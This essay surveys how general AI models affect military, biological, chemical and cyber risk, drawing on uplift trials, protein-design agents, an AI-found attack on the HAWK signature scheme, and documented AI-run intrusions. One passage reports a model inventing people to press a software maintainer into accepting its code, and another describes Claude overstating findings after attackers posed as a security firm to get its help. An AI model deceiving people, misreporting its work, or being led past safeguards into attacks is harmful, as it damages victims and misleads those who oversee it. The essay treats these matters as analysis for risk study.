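Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who previously worked at OpenAI, and her colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers' concern with hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from surveillance and targeting, where AI already determines who lives and who dies. Their example is a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hardly any model exceeded that threshold at the time, so in their view the order exempted the models that armed forces were using.

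In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using a supposed race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to justify military AI that would fail older safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found formal risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. He thought engineers should measure the risks and let democratic institutions decide how much to accept. Governments have not agreed on comparable figures for AI.

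General-purpose models have since become part of targeting as well. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes targeting as a chain of old vision programs and new language models, each of which passes its mistakes on to the next. She puts their baseline accuracy at 30 to 60 per cent. Outsiders have little chance of checking, since a military spokesperson said the United States had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

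Khlaaf is right that the harm is already happening and that AGI is no excuse for ignoring it. Her accuracy figure is less useful, because a system's accuracy depends on the task it performs. Her account of motives fits Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win a race, much better than it fits Rendall and colleagues, who take superintelligence just as seriously but oppose racing.

Unreliability also matters much more for some weapons than for others. A wrong name on a target list can get an innocent person killed, whereas an attacker who guesses wrong about how to break a code loses a little computing time and tries again. A model that is right half the time could be unfit to choose targets and still be very useful to someone who can easily check its answers.

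### One system for a whole plan

A state can already make specialised systems work together by employing people to pass results between them. A general system might plan the work and pass the results itself. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested how close language models had come to this in biology. They gave 15 models a computer-only project to redesign a viral protein with specialised software, and seven of the models refused every task. The paper withholds the name of the virus and the property involved.

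Writing the plan was the easy part. The best three models scored between 0.88 and 0.92 out of 1 for completeness, while 11 human experts, with an hour each and no AI, averaged 0.55. The specialised programs cannot write a plan. They predict a protein's shape or propose a sequence, and someone has to know when to use each one.

Carrying out the plan was much harder. Cai and colleagues divided it into eight steps and gave each model ten attempts at every step. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got full marks at least once on all eight. Multiplying its success rates gives a rough chance of getting through the whole project without a mistake:

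1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.027

That is less than 3 per cent, or about one complete run in 37. Even this overstates the success rate, because the testers supplied the correct results of earlier steps. However, a user who could recognise a failed step would need to repeat only that step, and at the same success rates would finish the project in about 14 step attempts on average. But recognising a failure takes expertise, so in this test the model would have been most useful to someone who already knew the field.

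*VibeProteinBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in harmless protein design. It compared general models with language models trained specifically for science, and none did well at every stage. Pass rates were much lower for engineering or generating proteins than for recognising their properties.

These results probably understate what the best models can do. The highest-scoring models in Cai and colleagues' test date from 2025, and those that refused included several of the strongest then available from OpenAI and Anthropic.

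### Running specialised tools for someone else

A general model does not have to be better than a specialised program if it can operate the program for someone who cannot. Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected language models to Rosetta, powerful protein-modelling software that is notoriously awkward to use. On a standard design task, the agent performed about as well as human experts and two AI models built for that purpose. It also did about as well as a human protocol when the design had to include a building block outside the 20 standard amino acids, a task the two specialised models could not attempt.

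The agent needed a lot of help, though. In one trial the language model correctly identified that a design contained too much proline, an amino acid, but then wrote a command that rewarded adding more. Longer instructions made little difference. Teneggi and colleagues had to invent a simpler command language and write programs to translate it into Rosetta's own. Beginners could not have done this, but they could use the finished agent, so one expert's work might let many other people use the software.

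Cai and colleagues also compared models and experts at operating a design tool. The experts averaged 0.86, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and better than Gemini 3 Pro at 0.76. Experts with the most relevant experience reached 0.94. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, scored only 0.29 and 0.48, but they often stopped before they had properly started. In the runs they continued, they scored 0.97 and 0.96. These higher scores overstate the models' ability because they leave out the abandoned runs, though stopping early looks easier to correct than being unable to use the software.

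None of this shows how far an untrained person would get, because Cai and colleagues tested models and experts separately and all the work took place on a computer. But it does show that calling specialised AI dangerous enough ignores who is using it. A design program that only a few thousand people can operate poses a different sort of risk when a chatbot can operate it for everyone else.

### Moving to a new target

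People can also redirect specialised systems to new targets, but they have to do much of the work themselves. When researchers wanted MegaSyn to help design antiviral drugs, they first trained new prediction models on 506 molecules with known effects on the coronavirus, according to *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*. The program then produced 200 designs, and the researchers chose two to make. A program that recognises destroyers would need new pictures before it could recognise tanks. Under Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation, a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count as a weapon.

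The most impressive evidence that a general model can avoid this limit comes from code-breaking. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. An international team (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026) designed it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000.

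The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics that HAWK relies on. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, but another kept working on it. The two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack succeeded.

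For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical, because the work continues to grow exponentially with the size of the key. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but would remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK appealing. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

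Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling and needs an impossible amount of data, but it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model's first responses described the task as hopeless, and its operator then sent a few messages telling it to stop looking for easy results. The model worked in a software framework that a researcher had built for proposing and testing ideas, but it was the same model that attacked HAWK.

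*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, calls the HAWK attack "very meaningful" but stresses that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, because the model had applied familiar tools more thoroughly than people had. By December models were producing new research mathematics, so this limit may no longer hold. Anthropic's comparison is with human reviewers, so it doesn't show what a specialised AI system might have achieved with the same budget.

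The result is stronger evidence about cyber weapons than about physical ones. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack on a deliberately weakened example and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result was harder to verify, and two researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident in it. A new missile or disease would be harder still to verify, because computing can't replace every real-world test. A general model may move easily from attacking one cryptographic scheme to attacking another, but have much more difficulty moving from there to designing a warhead.

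### Military ability as a by-product

Anthropic says that a year before the HAWK result, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. It links the change to the same abilities that let models solve open problems in pure mathematics. If that is right, the progress that mathematicians welcomed also made models better at breaking codes.

Specialised civilian AI can also have military by-products. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza, which someone could misuse to help a virus bind to cells. But the by-product stays close to the original purpose. An antibody model is unlikely to become good at hacking after an update, and a government that wants to review it knows it needs a biologist. Reviewing an improved general model might take a biologist, a cryptographer and an artillery officer, and its makers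 might still not think to test the ability that turns out to matter.

Armies also benefit from work that companies did for civilian customers. In AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war*, Khlaaf called Israel's use of American models the first confirmation that commercial AI was being used directly in warfare. But *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf and her colleagues, describes AI companies working with armed forces to train general models further on military data, which suggests that civilian training alone does not give armies everything they want.

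### Taking out the dangerous part

The comparison with specialised systems only partly supports the claim, sometimes made, that dangerous abilities are harder to remove from a general system because its skills are so entangled. MegaSyn has to predict toxicity to avoid it, so a version that could not predict toxicity would be worse at finding safe medicines. By contrast, the seven models that refused Cai and colleagues' tasks could still write software or translate a letter. Their refusals would frustrate someone working on a vaccine, but most users would never notice them.

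A general model can also recognise a worrying request and decline it, whereas a molecule generator optimises for whatever its user specifies. Refusal is an imperfect safeguard, though, as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B refused some of the protein tasks on one run and attempted them on another. For specialised tools, Ekins mostly suggests controlling the user instead, for instance by requiring people to join a waiting list or use the program only through a monitored connection.

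Removing knowledge from a general model is much harder than teaching the model to refuse. Khlaaf and colleagues worry most about personal data, which commercial models absorb during training and which an enemy might use to identify targets. They found no reliable way to remove it, and cite research in which attempts to delete one person's data made that data easier to reconstruct. The builder of a specialised model can more simply leave sensitive data out from the start. This is no guarantee of safety, since MegaSyn generated VX although its training data contained no nerve agents.

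### Where specialised systems are still better

General AI takes more money and computing power than specialised AI. Finding the HAWK attack cost about $100,000, while MegaSyn needed six hours on an old desktop computer. A drone has little room for hardware or batteries, and if it depends on a large model in a distant data centre, an enemy can jam the connection. A small program on board keeps working without a connection. Steering a drone into a tank doesn't require the ability to write essays or prove theorems, so the hardware to support those abilities would add unnecessary weight.

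Specialised systems also remain better at many of the tasks they were built for, a point Khlaaf and colleagues make about military models in general. In biology, language models have mostly learned to operate specialised programs rather than replace them, and the agent that Teneggi and colleagues built only matched its specialised rivals on the tasks those rivals were designed for. An AGI might therefore rely heavily on specialised AI, just as human experts do.

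A narrow purpose also makes testing easier. An army can measure how often a program finds a radar in fog and reject it if the success rate is too low, but it cannot run an equivalent test on a system that might do almost anything. Commercial general models are also vulnerable because they learn from enormous collections of web pages, where an enemy could plant misleading material.

### New in kind or only in scale

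Generality mainly adds scale for a rich state. Such a state already employs planners, weapons engineers and people who can retrain a program for a new target. It has target lists, self-guiding drones and teams of hackers, and its chemists could repeat the MegaSyn experiment. AGI would let it do these things faster and with fewer people. Governments would face more of a danger they already know, though the increase could still change the outcome of a war.

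A small group without such staff would gain little from another specialised program, because nobody in the group could choose the right program, run it and interpret the results. A general system could supply that missing competence, which makes this a new kind of risk. So far the evidence for it comes almost entirely from tasks done on a computer, and it is strongest for cyberattacks, where the rest of the job is done on a computer too.

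Unplanned abilities are also a new kind of problem, and they affect every user. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* says the danger in Dubber and Lazar's argument comes from integration rather than invention, and warns that rules for training the most advanced models could fail to cover it. Rules for specialised weapons could just as easily fail to cover a civilian model that learns to break codes while its makers try to improve its mathematics.

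Generality may change accidents more than any other danger. A program that recognises warships can mistake a ferry for a destroyer, and hundreds of people can die if a commander trusts it. But it cannot decide that the quickest way to sink the destroyer is to trick a dockyard worker into leaving a hatch open. Mythos 5 used similar deception when it invented people to press a software maintainer into accepting its code. An engineer can list in advance most of the ways a recognition program might fail, but nobody can do this for a system that chooses its own methods.

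## Does AI help untrained people make biological or chemical weapons?

The argument about novices depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available help, such as the internet. A model can give a perfect answer about a weapon and still provide no uplift if the same answer is in a textbook or the reader cannot do the work. Researchers estimate uplift in three main ways, none of which involves making a weapon.

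Knowledge tests put questions directly to the model. They are quick to repeat on every new model, but they don't test how people use it. In planning exercises, people write a plan with or without AI, and experts mark it. This shows whether AI helps someone think through a whole project, but not whether the plan would work. Randomised laboratory trials test practical skill using harmless tasks. Researchers randomly choose who gets AI, so if the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause. These trials are slow and expensive, and they reveal little about the parts of an attack that happen outside the laboratory.

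The first tests were planning exercises. In 2024 RAND had small teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

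### Models that outscore virologists

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems such as working out why an experiment went wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on a four-statement question and one time in 1,024 on a ten-statement question. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent.

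OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists in early 2025 on a test of questions from their own specialities, according to one of the organisers of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the test, and it later reported 58 per cent for Mythos 5.1 on a slightly updated version. When models did worse than experts, their low scores were some evidence that they were safe. High scores are harder to interpret because they don't show what a beginner could do with the model.

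In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

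AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than a threefold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, better than the experts. With AI, they also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

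This is a large effect, but the comparison with experts favours the novices, who had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. Much of the evidence also comes from the same ten people. On one task, AI users did no better than the control group (53 against 58 per cent), perhaps because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. How much a model helps depends on how good people's other sources are.

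The novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, they scored 25 per cent and a model alone scored 49 per cent. The novices presumably rejected correct answers or did not ask for them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the non-profit organisation Active Site ran the most important trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

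Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, some safety training and a goal for each task, but no other instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

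Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the change.

The partial results are more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more AI users than internet users. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing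 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it agrees with the stage-by-stage figures, and a modest benefit is a better reading of the trial than no benefit.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The details of the trial support the sceptics' argument about tacit skill less than the main result does. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, a skill that experts had expected to require a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so people seem to pick up some tacit skill from videos.

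The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks to study the DNA task. This task starts with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely at a computer. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The original count had suggested that the difficulty was in the hands-on work, because 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 had finished the task. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

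Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate of 12 out of 56. If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that a better model could have helped a good deal even if no one's lab skills had improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

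Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for security is unwise. The trial partly supports them, because five people completed the core tasks without AI. But 144 of the 153 participants failed, despite free equipment and eight weeks to practise. The organisers had also simplified some of the work, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. The need for tacit skill seems to keep out most beginners, but not all of them.

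### Trials by developers

Some AI companies run their own trials before releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the drafts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

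Most of Anthropic's 2026 trials used trained scientists. To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus, which scientists had already done and published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Mythos Preview did about as well working alone as an agent, averaging 4.0.

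By June, Anthropic was less sure of its models' limits. It tested Mythos 5 with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of planning a biological attack, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that each team's 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

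Anthropic took this as its strongest evidence that the model could substitute for scarce experts. But six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer mattered, and the time saved is an estimate because no group worked without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

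There is less evidence about chemical weapons. Anthropic compared seven chemists who used Mythos 5 with a very small control group of three who had only the internet, and found that the model gave significant help. The resulting plans were plausible on paper, but the model made arithmetic errors and could not solve the problems of producing an agent in quantity. When experts later tried Mythos 5.1, two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero out of four.

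None of these participants was untrained, and the trials suggest that training matters a lot. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. This matches what happened to the novices in Active Site's trial. Evidence from actual use also suggests that training matters. The physician Céline Gounder describes five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the users were scientists (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). So the first person to do serious harm with AI's help might be a mediocre biologist rather than a complete beginner.

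Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its models give dangerous help to people with only a basic technical education, and it applies the safeguards as though they do. It is more confident that they cannot yet replace a world-leading weapons specialist. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses that human testers observed, such as poor strategic judgement. The testers' skill at getting good work out of the model therefore matters almost as much as the model's own ability.

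### Why the results conflict

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues found little, even though both used models from the middle of 2025. The main reason is that a written answer is only one part of a procedure. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI raises a novice's chance of getting each one right from 70 to 80 per cent. The chance of getting through all ten without a mistake rises from about 3 to 11 per cent. That is a large relative improvement, but nearly nine in ten novices would still fail, and a small trial might not detect the difference. Active Site let its participants repeat failed steps, which makes errors compound less.

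Novices may also have used the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment is an obvious thing to show an adviser. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

Developers release new models faster than researchers can complete trials of them. METR counts four new frontier models launched while Active Site's trial was running, and the paper did not appear until February 2026. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, mostly for preparation. Its results are good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026. The EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found newer models better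 at biology questions, though they still struggled to design a complete piece of circular DNA.

The studies are also hard to compare because some tested models with safeguards and others did not. The RAND participants in 2024 ran into refusals, whereas Active Site and Anthropic used models with protections removed. A test without safeguards shows what someone could do with a stolen model or an equally good open-weight one, but it overstates the help an ordinary customer would get if the safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues doubt that they do, because 89.6 per cent of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. However, many of the questions were examination questions rather than requests for a weapon, so even a good filter might have let them through.

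Small trials can also miss rare successes that would matter greatly to a security service. If one novice in 100 could complete a dangerous procedure with AI, a group of 77 would have a 46 per cent chance of containing no such person. Every participant would then fail, even though about ten people would succeed if 1,000 tried.

None of these studies tested whether people could obtain the materials. Active Site stocked the laboratory, and planners only had to write down what they would buy. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still hinders people who want these weapons. A model that taught laboratory work perfectly might add little risk if suppliers refused to sell to the people it had trained, but a good deal more if suppliers did not check who their customers were.

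### What forecasters expect

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the Active Site result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual figures were much lower, at 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners.

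The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. These estimates include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result. Thirty of them did not change their estimate.

When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because skill is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon, and predicted success rates with AI of 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

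These numbers are useful mainly as a record of informed opinion. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The same people had just badly misjudged a simpler question. Parry and colleagues also note that models have improved on knowledge tests faster than most forecasters expected. The forecast for 2030 could easily be too low.

### A result that would settle it

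The most informative next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models. Its author at METR wants a new trial about every six months, with knowledge tests in between. The new trial should add a group of trained biologists for comparison and require participants to complete one harmless project, from ordering materials to the finished product. It should also teach the AI users how to use the models well, since a determined attacker would have time to learn.

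If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, a trial with about 50 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Such a result would show that AI gives beginners a skill that most of them could not otherwise get. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, and nobody has run a laboratory trial close to that size.

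A negative result would be convincing only if the models had given correct advice. Otherwise it would mainly show the limits of those models, and the next release could overturn it. Chemistry would need a separate trial, since Danzig thinks it is easier than biology to learn from a recipe. A model that barely helps a beginner grow a virus might help the same person much more in making a poison.

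## Do attackers or defenders gain more in cyberspace?

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and by late 2026 governments and security companies had described real attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. Software makers, meanwhile, were using AI to find and repair more flaws than ever before. The offence-defence balance measures whether such a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

### The race between exploitation and repair

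Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaw. An attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack and pick a victim, while a defender has to write a repair, test that it breaks nothing else, publish it and get it onto every affected machine. Getting the repair onto every machine is usually the slowest step, because the machines belong to many owners, some of whom cannot switch off a hospital or factory system whenever an update arrives.

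Publishing a fix also shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, and they can then try to exploit it before owners install the update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much speed matters. Suppose that every ten days, owners update half of the machines that still need a repair. The share still exposed when attackers are ready is then:

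- Attack ready after 30 days: 0.5^3 = 12.5%
- Attack ready after 2 days: 0.5^0.2 ≈ 87%

The attackers can reach seven times as many machines without anyone finding a new flaw. To return the exposed share to 12.5 per cent, owners would have to update half of the machines still exposed every 16 hours. Two days is a plausible figure. Security Boulevard's *Ransomware Victims up 389%, TTE in Less Than Two Days* (2026) takes it from a report by FortiGuard Labs, part of a company that sells security products.

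### From espionage to theft

The first well-documented campaign run largely by AI was espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group used the company's model Claude to attack other organisations. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, identifies the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. They got Claude to help by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences.

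Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion, according to ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*. If the human part took as long as before, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The actual increase is probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so people had to check its work.

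This campaign was unusual for its time. Malwarebytes, another security company, reported that people still carried out most intrusions manually in 2025 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). A February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues relied on AI companies' own analyses, which indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to assist their operations.

By the autumn, attackers had cheaper options. Defenders had built software that uses AI agents to probe their own networks for weaknesses, and attackers began using it on other people's networks. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

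In late November 2026 the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers breached two of them without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

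Four out of five is a poor estimate of how often such attacks work, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Five cases is also a small number compared with the 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure that Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) records for the first half of the year. The agency nevertheless called the new cases a shift in the threat, and it expects more attacks that are both fast and successful. In May, Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) had still described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear.

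The same week, Italy's incident response team reported cases it had observed directly in which AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours.

The clearest financial harm comes from India, where attackers made banks, other financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments send out money without authorisation. They altered business records or approvals, and the firms' own systems then made the payments as usual without raising an alert, so the attackers did not have to break the payment software. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In, the national response team, did not disclose the total stolen. India's cybercrime centre described "multi-crore" transactions, and a crore is 10 million rupees, or very roughly $100,000. CERT-In had earlier linked a wave of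 attacks on financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon, but it did not attribute these payments to anyone.

CERT-In also found that AI tools had cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. This matters more than the sums involved, because a bank that reviews unusual changes each morning might have caught the old kind of attack before the money left but would miss the new kind. The bank would need an independent check on each change of record before it paid, since software updates would not solve this problem either.

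The 3AM ransomware group, which locks victims' files until they pay, attacked schools in the UK using what the security firm Bitdefender calls a "hybrid" method. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, a person apparently chose the objectives, while an AI agent did the repetitive work, read the results and retried whatever had failed. Bitdefender inferred this from traces such as a command that didn't match the program's manual, a kind of mistake models make when they generate commands without checking the documentation. The inference is reasonable, but a more careful agent would leave fewer such traces, and investigators might then attribute its work to a person.

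AI did not need a new technique in any of these cases. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it has seen "are new or novel", and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The weaknesses include passwords left in shared code and systems with no login. Attackers can now try all such weaknesses quickly and cheaply.

### Counting the attacks that used AI

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported a much larger number in October 2026. The figure comes from Semperis, which sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*). The figure is therefore based on victims'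 survey answers rather than on investigators' examination of evidence.

"Linked" covers two different things. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) describes the attacks as having "weaponized AI in some way". It reports that 40 per cent of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and that 44 per cent said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. These add up to exactly 84, the headline figure. If Semperis added them to get it, the headline is correct only if no organisation experienced both. More importantly, a criminal who hijacks a company's AI assistant has not necessarily used AI to attack. The 40 per cent figure is closer to what most readers would take the headline to mean.

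The survey also seems to mix up victims and attacks. CBS News describes the 84 per cent as a share of victims, while Semperis calls it a share of attacks. The two shares would differ a good deal, because 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered several attacks in a year. A company that suffered five attacks, one of them with AI, would count as a victim of AI even though only a fifth of the attacks on it used AI.

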